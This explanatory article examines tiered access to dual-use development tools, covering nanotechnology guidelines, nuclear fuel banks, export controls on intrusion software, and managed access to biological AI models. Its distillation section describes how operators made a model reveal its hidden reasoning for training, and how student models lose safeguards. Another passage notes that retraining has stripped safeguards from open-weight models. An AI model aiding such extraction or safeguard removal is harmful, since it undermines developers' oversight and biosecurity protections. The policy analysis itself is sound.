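# Tiered access to the development tools of dual-use technologies

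## Restricting the tools while leaving the products open

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. One proposal for governing such technologies restricts the development tools, meaning the equipment, software, data or AI models that people use to design or make things. Most of the resulting products, such as drugs, patched programs and manufactured devices, remain open. People get the riskier tools only after passing a check and accepting rules of conduct, while anyone may have a product that meets the rules for products.

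The first clear statement of the idea appeared in June 2000 in version 3.7 of the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology, published by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, California. Under one principle, the capability to develop molecular manufacturing should be limited, whenever possible, to "responsible actors that have agreed to use the Guidelines", but end products that satisfy the Guidelines need no such limit. Another principle makes an exception for products whose availability would put global security at risk.

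Proponents of molecular manufacturing expected it to build almost any object cheaply and with molecular precision, from spacecraft parts to surgical tools small enough to repair a cell. They feared the factory more than most of its products, such as running shoes, because someone could reprogram a general-purpose factory to make weapons or copies of itself.

Nobody has built such a factory. In a 1989 MIT course paper on regulating the technology, Forrest reported estimates of its arrival that ran from 2000 to 2030. In a January 2000 talk, *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, Jacobstein said researchers usually guessed 2010 to 2020. Khushf (2004), in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, found that many scientists regarded the project as science fiction and that only one company, Zyvex, had the stated goal of pursuing it. Carbon nanotubes and scanning microscopes exist and are called nanotechnology,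 but Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that they do not allow programmable manufacturing of large structures. So the proposal has never been tried on the technology it was meant for.

### How the Guidelines came about

The split between tool and product is older than the Guidelines. In the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, the engineer Eric Drexler and his co-authors sorted nanomachines into "experimental devices" and "approved products". Researchers would build experimental devices only inside microscopic sealed laboratories that let nothing out except information. A designer in Texas could run experiments in a laboratory in Maine. Once a device had passed inspection, special-purpose machines would make it cheaply for everybody.

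Drexler and his co-authors argued that regulators should draw the boundary where it troubles legitimate users least, because rules so tight that people had to break them to get anything done would produce holdouts and underground work. They assumed that someone would eventually escape the rules and build novel weapons, so they presented regulation only as a way to buy time for defences.

Twelve people wrote the first draft of the Guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, on February 19–21, 1999. Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research foundation, sponsored the workshop. Participants included Drexler, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. The group modeled the draft on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA, which grew out of a pause that biologists had imposed on some of their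 own gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s. Privately funded laboratories had kept submitting their work for review under the NIH guidelines voluntarily.

When the computer scientist Bill Joy warned against self-replicating technologies in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, the workshop group was still arguing over whether its text was ready for wide publication. According to Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), Foresight invited Joy to a session on version 3.6 in May, Joy suggested an insurance requirement for developers, and version 3.7 was published on the web after being revised in response to the feedback. The Foresight Institute's press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), put full development decades away, which left time to debate enforcement. Foresight had hoped that organisations funding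 the research would adopt the text, but Jacobstein concedes that its open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation made acceptance difficult.

The Foresight Institute changed which tools it restricted in later drafts. Version 4, from 2004, recast the text as self-assessment scorecards and restricted only manufacturing systems that can replicate themselves. It left special-purpose machines as open as their products unless there was a specific risk. Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, had just argued that molecular factories could work without any self-replicating parts, and a single machine removed from such a factory's production line would be inert. By version 6, in 2006, Jacobstein thought the main risk of such factories was what people make with them, and no longer the machinery.

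In that light, "tool" had stood in for what alarmed the authors, a machine that could make anything and copy itself. Once they could picture tools without those properties, they saw little reason to restrict them. Anyone who applies the scheme to another technology has to ask which property of the tool causes the harm.

### The four parts

Version 3.7 has four parts that are not specific to nanotechnology: a distinction between tools and products, vetted users, a code of conduct, and tiers of access. It develops some of these much more fully than others.

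The line between tools and products is the clearest of them, though it does not leave products entirely unrestricted. A product is exempt only if it satisfies the Guidelines, so somebody has to inspect it. The design rules suggest what an inspector would look for, such as dependence on an artificial fuel not found in nature or a termination date in the device's program.

A vetted user is a person or organisation whose identity, affiliation or purpose somebody has checked before giving access. The Guidelines reserve the technology for "responsible actors" but provide no test of responsibility and no body to apply one. Jacobstein acknowledged in 2006 that people had obvious difficulty agreeing on who the responsible parties are. A common way to vet users now is the know-your-customer check, which comes from banking. The supplier verifies who a customer is and what the purchase is for.

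A code of conduct is a set of written rules on safe and legitimate use that a user accepts as a condition of access. The code was the Guidelines themselves, which forbid, for example, artificial replicators that can copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment. The Guidelines left enforcement mostly to later versions, for which the ideas included insurance discounts and random inspections.

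Under tiered access, riskier tools, or fuller forms of access to them, require stronger evidence of who the user is and why they need access. Version 3.7 contains only a basic form of this idea. It includes a remark that the technologies differ widely in risk and a rule that willingness to self-regulate should be one condition for the "advanced forms". Forrest had gone further eleven years earlier by proposing three levels of review. Existing agencies would handle products that contained no assemblers, the molecular machines that do the building. A specialist agency would examine products with assemblers that cannot copy themselves. Anything with self-copying assemblers would face the strictest review and perhaps wait until better test facilities existed.

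An arrangement with tiers of this sort is called tiered access. Some writers prefer managed, structured or trusted access.

A quarry needs a licence to buy blasting charges and has to follow rules for storing and firing them, but anyone may buy the gravel. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, also used explosives as a comparison when he considered licensing "dependable professionals" to work with the riskiest nanotechnology, such as general-purpose replicators. He expected little from licensing, because people get round explosives controls by mixing fuel oil with fertiliser, or by theft, bribery and blackmail, and he thought determined offenders would get round nanotechnology controls in the same ways. The comparison also makes restricting only the tools look better than it is, because gravel is harmless and some products of a powerful technology are not.

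### The alternatives in 2000

Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". According to an account of the essay on the website of the policy institute IATP, his precedent was the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons. He thought verifying relinquishment would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics, which makes his plan closer to the Guidelines than the disagreement suggests.

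The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied for the other side. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, called the developments inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight. Reynolds made the fuller case against prohibition:

- A narrow ban on assemblers would leave most of the enabling research legal and drive only the last steps underground, while a broad one would sweep in chip-making and much of biotechnology.
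- Researchers could hide the work, because it needed computers and microscopes that laboratories often built for themselves, and no enrichment plant or unusual chemical that an inspector could look for.
- Officials would have to approve in advance any research near the boundary, which would slow lawful science and still miss the illicit kind.
- A ban would have to be universal and perfect to do any good.

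The Guidelines also make that last objection. They say that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but a 99.99% effective one would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it. Reynolds raised the figure to 99.999% and argued that rogue states would then hold a monopoly on a powerful technology, while everyone else would lack the means to build countermeasures.

These percentages are hypothetical and illustrate the assumptions that a small hidden project can succeed and that only people who have the technology can defend against it. How well the first assumption holds varies a great deal between technologies. Jacobstein noted that the Soviet-era treaty against biological weapons failed to stop massive violations, whereas controls on nuclear weapons partly worked because the raw materials were hard to get.

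The argument also weakens the case for tiered access, because a group able to hide from a ban can hide from a licensing scheme. Unlike a ban, tiered access preserves a body of lawful developers who can build defences. That is a real advantage, but it gives no reason to think that vetting will keep the tools from the people who most want to misuse them.

Military control would also preserve a group of developers, though all their work would be classified. Reynolds expected planners to find this attractive and thought it less risky than prohibition. His objections came from the history of atomic secrecy, when US law treated some information as "born classified", or secret from the moment of discovery. One small company with no government contracts applied for a patent and learned that its invention included a secret concept from the production of fissionable material. Its staff then needed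 security clearances to access their own work. Reynolds expected worse trouble in a field where experiments are cheaper and knowledge is more widespread. He also feared that a military monopoly would put civilian benefits, including medical treatments, under the Pentagon's control.

Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, called for an "Inner Space Treaty", with a model text based on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Howard also drafted a fallback that would outlaw all nanoscale research and development. The Foresight Institute, in a notice of the same title on the article, objected that enforcing the fallback would halt nearly all scientific advance. The Monterey group saw reasonable arguments on both sides and endorsed no treaty. It worried that the United States and other countries that followed the rules would fall behind those that ignored them.

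The case for arms control nevertheless shows a gap in tiered access, which can keep a tool from terrorists but does little when the vetted users fear each other. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper from the University of Maryland, attributes the danger to rival states of roughly equal strength. Self-replicating factories would let each state multiply its arsenal quickly and at low cost, and each would feel pressure to start before the others did. Those states would probably count as responsible actors under any test they helped write.

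Open development had fewer advocates in this debate. Reynolds thought that leaving the field unregulated was politically unlikely, whatever its merits. He still saw some value in openness, reasoning that open-source software tends to be more reliable because many people can inspect it, and that open designs for nanotechnology might resist abuse better for the same reason. He admitted that openness could conflict with other forms of control, and it plainly conflicts with a rule that limits development capability to approved users.

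Reynolds favoured modest regulation with strong civilian research, and regarded the Guidelines, which he had helped to write, as a promising start. His main evidence was the success of the NIH guidelines, but it supports his view less than he thought. Those guidelines dealt chiefly with accidents, such as an engineered microbe escaping from a laboratory, whereas he considered deliberate abuse the real problem with nanotechnology. Researchers' willingness to follow safety rules reveals little about how to stop someone who means harm.

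### Where the idea applies now

Tiered access has since spread to artificial intelligence. The main candidates are general AI models with strong hacking or biology skills, and biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms.

An owner's control over a software tool depends on how users reach it. Under hosted access, an AI model stays on its owner's servers and users send requests to it, usually through a programming interface (API), so the owner can monitor, limit or end their use. The owner can instead give users the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model without its developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a developer who later decides to vet users cannot recall the copies.

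Hosted access closely resembles the sealed laboratory of 1991, in that the user is remote and the tool never leaves the building. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) describes a similar arrangement on a larger scale, a self-contained factory under central control that would be safe enough for wide use because of its design rather than because of who used it. But the sealed laboratory was supposed to be safe because only information could get out, and an AI model's output is information. The design of a dangerous organism or a working attack program can do harm after it leaves the server.

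Governments also have an older instrument, export controls, which require a licence before listed items, or items for certain users or uses, go to foreign countries or persons. Two US terms matter for AI. A "deemed export" is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department sends an "is informed" letter to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a given export, without publishing a rule.

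## Deciding which tools to restrict

A rule that restricts tools but leaves their products open suits some technologies much better than others. Four questions, based on the ways such a rule could fail, help identify which. They are not any agency's official criteria.

1. Can someone rebuild the tool from the product?
2. Are suppliers few, and is the tool hard to copy?
3. Does the tool add much to what an ill-intentioned user already has?
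4. Can anyone check the products?

If buyers can work backwards from a product to the tool that made it, every sale gives away part of what the rule protects. Buyers can't recover a factory from a running shoe, but a self-replicating device may carry a description of how to build itself. The Foresight Institute's nanotechnology Guidelines therefore recommend that designers encrypt that description so that any copying error scrambles it, and that they encrypt devices' instructions to discourage piracy. A product can also offer a shortcut without giving away the whole tool, as reactor fuel does.

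A licensing scheme is easiest to run when there are few suppliers. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) compares large language models with biological AI tools. Training GPT-4, then the most capable language model, reportedly cost about $63 million, and the White House's voluntary safety commitments initially covered only seven companies. Training RoseTTAFold, a popular model for predicting how proteins fold, took four weeks on eight graphics processors, which anyone could rent for about $10,000. Academic and start-up laboratories around the world were building such tools, often as open-source projects. Prices and models have changed since 2023, but this gap explains why a rule could cover the makers of large language models and miss most makers of biological AI tools.

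Restricting a tool that does little for an attacker burdens lawful users and does little to improve security. How much a tool adds depends on who the attacker is. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse of biological AI tools to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as state weapons programmes, because making and delivering a biological agent was still hard. Those groups are also the most able to build their own tools, so vetting would hinder them least. Moulange and colleagues also predicted that more people would be able to misuse the tools as they became easier to use. A ready-made tool would help those newcomers more, so restricting it would hinder them more.

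Products can stay openly available only if someone can tell the harmful ones from the rest. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a batch of uranium. A DNA supplier can compare an order with the sequences of known pathogens, although Moulange and colleagues warn that protein-folding models could help someone evade the screening software. Software is harder to judge because someone can use the same few lines of code to prove to a vendor that its program has a flaw or to break into a bank, and nothing in the code shows which its author intends.

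Restricting a tool will fail if people can reconstruct it from its products or if anyone can copy it. If the tool adds little to what people can do without it, restricting it is not worthwhile, even if the restriction works. If nobody can check the products for harm, regulators must either leave harmful products unrestricted or license the products too, which removes the reason for distinguishing them from tools.

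The table applies the questions to four pairs of tool and product. Its entries for molecular manufacturing rest on what proponents expected, since nobody has built the tool.

| Tool and product | Can someone rebuild the tool from the product? | Few suppliers, hard to copy? | Does the tool add much for an ill-intentioned user? | Can anyone check the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant and reactor fuel | No, but fuel shortens the path to weapons material | Yes | Yes, it can make weapons material | Yes, by measurement and inspection |
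| DNA synthesiser and ordered DNA | No | Partly: each machine sold is another place to make DNA | Yes, if it lets the user avoid a supplier's screening | Mostly, though some disguised sequences may pass |
| AI model and its outputs | Partly, through distillation | Yes for the largest models, no for many biological AI tools | Varies with the model and the user's skill | Often not, because one output can serve attack and defence |
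| Molecular factory and its goods | Yes, if the goods include self-copying devices | Unknown, though Reynolds thought researchers could easily hide the work | Yes, if it works as proponents expected | Only if designers build in limits that inspectors can verify |

An enrichment plant comes closest to meeting every criterion. It is also the tool for which governments have gone furthest towards guaranteeing the product, enriched uranium, to those without a plant.

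### Enrichment plants and reactor fuel

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Most power reactors need fuel with a few per cent, and a weapon typically needs about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium to either level, so a state that owns an enrichment plant for its reactors, unlike one that only buys fuel, has most of what it needs to make bomb material.

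Fuel can still help a buyer make a weapon, however. Enriching uranium to the few per cent used in reactor fuel takes most of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade, so a buyer with a small hidden enrichment plant would have much less left to do. Spent fuel also contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract. Suppliers therefore attach conditions to fuel sales and send inspectors to monitor the fuel.

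A country that buys nuclear fuel worries that its supplier might cut it off. Building its own enrichment plant would solve that problem, but other countries would fear that it might misuse the plant. In December 2010 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, approved a fuel reserve for states whose supply fails. Frontline, an Indian magazine, described the reserve as a way to dissuade countries from building enrichment plants that they might misuse.

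The bank is at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. It opened on 17 October 2019, when the first 32 cylinders arrived, and the remaining 28 followed that December. According to the IAEA, it holds 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, typically enough for one full core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three reloads. Donors including the United States, the European Union, Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, gave $150 million. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, says this covers the estimated costs of 20 years of operation. A country with several large reactors could use up the stock in a single round of refuelling, so the bank could supply a state during an interruption but not replace its suppliers.

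The IAEA sets strict terms for drawing on the reserve:

- Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted supply to a nuclear power plant, and the state must have failed to get fuel from the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens its nuclear material to IAEA inspection.
- The agency's latest report must have found no diversion of declared material, and its board must have no safeguards issue concerning the state under consideration.
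- The state must pay the full cost of restocking the bank.
- The uranium may serve only as power-reactor fuel, and the state may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the agency agrees.

The ban on further enrichment addresses the head start that fuel gives toward weapons-grade uranium, and the ban on reprocessing prevents states from extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The product is therefore open to any state that accepts inspection, which is much less open than the Foresight drafters had in mind for consumer goods.

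States without enrichment plants object to arrangements in which existing owners keep their plants and everyone else buys fuel, because these would make their dependence permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises a right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, and many of these states read that right as covering enrichment. The IAEA has taken care to answer this objection by saying that its fuel bank does not affect states' rights to develop their own fuel-cycle facilities. The bank gives states a reason to forgo enrichment but does not oblige them to do so.

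The bank's terms partly support the objection. A state cannot draw on the bank while its dealings with inspectors are before the IAEA board, and such a state is also among the most likely to find suppliers unwilling to sell. A supplier would say that this is the purpose of the condition, but for a government that fears a politically motivated cut-off, it makes the guarantee weakest when relations are worst.

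It is hard to say whether the bank has dissuaded anyone. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites the plant's operator as saying that no state had asked for the reserve since it opened. One would expect this if the commercial market worked well, but also if governments did not much value the guarantee. The reasoning behind the bank still applies to other tools. People shut out of a tool have less reason to build their own if they can count on getting what it makes. The owner of a hosted AI model can withdraw it at any time, so its users have no such assurance unless someone provides it.

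### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments tried a similar division for hacking software in 2013, with much worse results. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, added surveillance and hacking tools to its list. According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), Britain and France negotiated the new entries because the Arab Spring had revealed that repressive governments were using Western commercial software to spy on dissidents.

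The members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective measures. It must also either extract data from a device or change the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. The members listed the systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. Hinck gives the toolkits that the firm Hacking Team sold for intrusive surveillance as an example of what the entry was meant to cover.

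Exempting the malicious code itself was sensible because security researchers constantly send each other samples, and requiring a licence for each one would have slowed the people who write the defences. The US Commerce Department stressed that sending samples abroad would need no licence.

Problems arose when the department turned the agreement into a draft rule, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination but Canada, with almost no exceptions outside US government business. The department promised favourable review for certain recipients, including many US subsidiaries and the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would have presumptively denied licences for items that had or supported "rootkit" or "zero-day" capabilities. A rootkit hides an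 intruder's presence in a system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The department said the entries would include commercial penetration-testing products, which companies use to find flaws in their own networks by attacking them.

Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, explained in a public comment why exempting the samples did not help much. Researchers also need to exchange explanations of why an exploit works and tools for producing others like it, because they need that general understanding to defend against a whole class of attacks. But a detailed explanation of an unknown flaw also lets someone exploit it, and the rule would have treated that explanation as technology for developing intrusion software.

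The wording also caught plainly defensive tools:

- A malware sandbox runs captured malicious code in isolation and communicates with it so that analysts can watch what it does. Most antivirus engines contain one.
- Some recovery programs exploit flaws in ransomware to extract the key and restore the victim's files.
- Automatic exploit generators show a vendor that a flaw is real and that existing protections do not stop an attack.
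- Training courses and hacking competitions use deliberately vulnerable programs, which students learn to break into.

Bratus also objected that talking to his graduate students about unpublished work could have counted as a deemed export, since many of them were foreign nationals. The rule exempted published material, but companies often shared their findings only under non-disclosure agreements, which kept the work unpublished and subject to the rule. He also argued that the controls would favour attackers, because defenders depend on automation to protect large numbers of machines.

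Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) read the text differently, maintaining that the controls did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. That is right about the entry for exploits themselves, but it does not address explanations and generating tools, which the separate entry on technology covered. EFF (2015), a digital-rights group, placed more of the blame on the US government, arguing that the American draft went much further than the British version of the same agreement.

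The department received almost 300 comments. *Information Security Controls* (2021), by the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, later summarized the main complaints. Commenters said that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. The government dropped the draft and went back to renegotiate. According to Hinck, the other members refused narrower language in December 2016 and accepted changes a year later.

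The 2017 amendments changed the software entry to cover programs specially designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything that operated or communicated with it. New notes to the software and technology entries exempted programs that only deliver basic updates, as well as technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Summary of Changes*, 2017). Hinck pointed out that the broad definition of intrusion software remained, and that it was unclear how the new language would treat legitimate tools used for neither disclosure nor incident response.

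The United States adopted the controls in an October 2021 rule, along with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The text in force in August 2026, from eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, allows exports to most destinations without a licence. It excludes many foreign governments and the countries under the strictest US restrictions. In a further group of countries, which includes China, private recipients may receive the intrusion-related items if they are banks, insurers, civilian medical institutions or subsidiaries of US companies. Other private recipients in those countries may receive them for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission.

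Few shipments now need a licence. In the product categories that already existed, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted 980 shipments in 2020, of which 120 went to countries where it expected the licence exception not to apply. It had no equivalent count for the new categories. The bureau's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirms that the cybersecurity entries still do not cover exploits themselves. The entries also do not cover any software that its maker has published.

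Hacking tools were a poor candidate for restriction from the start under the four tests. Attackers could already download capable frameworks such as Metasploit, which defenders also use, and inspecting a tool or exploit doesn't establish what its owner intends to do with it. Negotiators spent four years refining the description of the tool, but most of the relief for legitimate users came from provisions about who receives an item and for what purpose. This supports vetting users, which ACE does crudely, by country and type of organisation, and suggests that even a good technical definition would not make vetting unnecessary.

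### Distillation

Selling access to an AI model can also give customers a tool for developing other models, because they can train those models on its answers. This method is called distillation. A developer sends the stronger model, called the teacher, a very large number of questions, stores the replies and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the method as widely used and legitimate. Distillation requires the teacher's answers but not its weights, so keeping a model on its owner's servers does not prevent it.

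Inspecting the answers one by one does not solve the problem either, because each could pass any reasonable check. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a student model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may pick up skills that also serve attacks. The student would then have some of the teacher model's ability without the safeguards that made the teacher refuse dangerous requests.

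The most useful training material is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. Developers now hide much of this reasoning, and distillers try to extract it. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes the largest campaign Anthropic had measured. According to Anthropic, operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Anthropic's model Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then used the records to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, peaking at almost three million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. In February it had reported 16 million exchanges by three other Chinese laboratories, through about 24,000 such accounts.

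These numbers come from a company with a commercial interest in stopping its rivals, and they measure the rivals' effort rather than the skill they gained. US security agencies have backed the general charge. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and states that distillation significantly shortened their development times and cut their training costs.

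Distillation copies a tool only in part, and it requires a capable model to serve as the student, the computing power to train it and engineers who know how. A lone criminal has none of these, so the tool's capabilities leak first to rival developers. They can reach everyone else if a rival then publishes its model's weights. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports Anthropic's account of one such case, in which the Chinese company Zhipu distilled hacking skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. A US government centre later rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations yet released, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to get round. It is not clear from these facts how much of the model's skill came from distillation and how much from Zhipu's own work.

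Owners can make extraction much harder. OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could recover hidden reasoning from an earlier exchange. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against the older GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has stronger ones. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic's measures include a classifier that detects extraction attempts, tighter usage limits for accounts that persist, and a ban on new accounts editing the earlier context of a conversation. Some developers had to update their software as a result, and the filters can block legitimate requests, though in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

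Anthropic expects distillers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to beat the new defences. Distillers also spread their requests across several companies' models and cloud services, so one careful owner cannot stop them alone. Owners cannot hide the final answers either, because customers pay for them.

How easily a model can be copied from its answers also matters in law. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the US government could argue that the risk of distillation makes access to a model equivalent to release of the model itself. The essay is sceptical, because US rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The comparison with object code is fair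 while extraction stays slow and inefficient, but it looks weaker when a campaign collects almost three million answers a day.

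## Rating the tools and setting the tiers

Most biological AI tools pose little danger. A program that predicts whether two proteins will bind is useful to drug companies but of little help to someone who wants to start an epidemic. Anyone who wants to restrict only the dangerous tools has to rate every tool first and then decide what to require of users at each rating.

In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the non-profit group that helped pay for the IAEA's fuel bank, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The framework sets four risk levels and crosses them with two forms of access. It draws on interviews with 15 people and on six case studies of organisations that had restricted access to their data or tools or had considered doing so. It is voluntary guidance for developers.

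| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model trained on varied protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
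| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new data on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Above level 1, hosting a tool on its owner's server lowers the proof a user must give by one step. For example, a user of a hosted level 4 tool must give the same proof as a user who downloads a level 3 tool.

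### What sets the level

A developer starts with the harm that the tool could help someone do. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool. Software that predicts a pathogen's properties might identify changes that make it more virulent, for example, and software that designs genomes might help a pathogen escape detection. The more a tool could contribute to such a scenario, the higher its level. Some features can then raise it further:

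- **New experimental data.** Data on pathogens are scarce, so a model trained or tested on fresh laboratory results may have abilities that models built on public data lack. Large amounts of new pathogen data, or repeated cycles of experiment and retraining, might justify level 4.
- **Novel designs.** A model may deserve a higher level if it can produce working molecules very unlike those in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed that they work.
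- **Generality.** A model that makes designs or predictions across many organisms may deserve a higher level than one confined to a single organism.

Carter and Butchello give no formula for combining these features, and their examples show why one would help. The level 2 model is highly general, yet it ranks below a gene-therapy model that probably works on only one virus. The ranking is defensible because nobody has validated the general model in a laboratory, and an attacker would have to find out which of its outputs worked.

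But a rating describes a tool as its developer released it, and a user who holds the weights can change the tool. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a general genome model that resembles the level 2 example. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, out of the training data, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. Some of the paper's authors later trained it further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. A rating that ignores such retraining will be too low for any model whose weights are in circulation.

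### What a release gives away

A developer can release a model's code, its training data or its weights, and each gives away something different.

The code contains the model's architecture and algorithms. Reviewers can often judge a developer's contribution from it, but the model can't make useful predictions until someone trains it. Anyone who has both the code and the training data can build an equivalent model, given enough skill and computing power. Carter and Butchello therefore count the release of code and data as a way to manage access only where training would be prohibitively expensive. Many biological tools don't meet that condition because they take only modest computing power to train. If the data are private, however, controlling access to them also controls access to the model.

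The weights and code together make up the finished model. Anyone who has both can pass the model on or remove its safeguards without anyone noticing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that retraining has already removed safeguards from open-weight models and recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents.

With hosted access, the owner keeps all of this and sees every request. The owner can flag an unusual number or pattern of queries, screen what users submit, and follow up with a user or refuse to answer. An owner who can catch misuse as it happens needs less assurance beforehand, which is the reason for the one-step reduction. Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. Arrangements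 like this one reflect commercial motives as well as safety concerns.

The reduction is justified only to the extent that the monitoring works. Carter and Butchello make the reduction conditional on "appropriate oversight" and concede that many of the methods are underdeveloped. A small laboratory that puts a level 3 tool online and never reads the logs would have relaxed its checks without any oversight to make up for it.

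Hosting also makes a tool easier to use, because the user no longer needs powerful computers or much technical skill. Carter and Butchello value this as fairer to researchers at poorly funded institutions. The same ease of use also helps unskilled attackers. The risk is greatest at level 2, where anyone may use the hosted tool without being checked and the owner can rely only on monitoring.

### From rating to access: a gene-therapy virus

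Gene therapies often use adeno-associated virus, or AAV, to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. AAV is not known to cause disease, but many people have antibodies from an earlier infection, and these can block the treatment. A model that designs AAV variants that evade those antibodies could make more patients treatable. A weapons maker would also want a virus that can evade human immunity.

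The developer of such a model would first compare it with the misuse scenarios for viral vector design. Those scenarios involve viruses with serious potential for harm, which AAV lacks, so the worry is that the model's capability might carry over to a more dangerous virus. Carter and Butchello think this unlikely and rate the model at level 3. They do not fully explain the rating, but presumably the model ranks above the harmless tools because it involves immune evasion, and below level 4 because its scope is narrow.

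A university researcher who wants to use the model on the developer's server has to be identifiable and legitimate. The developer could establish both with an automated check of her email address and confirmation of her affiliation. The developer could also program the server to flag any sequence she submits from a virus other than AAV.

If she wants to download the model, she also needs a reason, such as reproducing a published result or adapting the model to her own therapy. The developer should check her identity more thoroughly, perhaps by video call, and have her accept a licence that forbids passing the model on. Unlike at level 4, she does not have to document a specific funded project.

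Suppose the developer makes thousands of the designed variants in a laboratory, retrains the model on the results and extends it to other viruses. The new data and greater generality would both support a level 4 rating, at which the researcher would need a reason even for hosted use. The framework does not specify how many variants or viruses would be enough to reach level 4.

### The Global Risk Index

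RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to rate tools across the whole field in their *Global Risk Index*, published in September 2025. Carter and Butchello adapted their misuse scenarios from the index. According to Zakaria (2026), the team defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and narrowed them to 57 finalists. It scored each finalist on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores.

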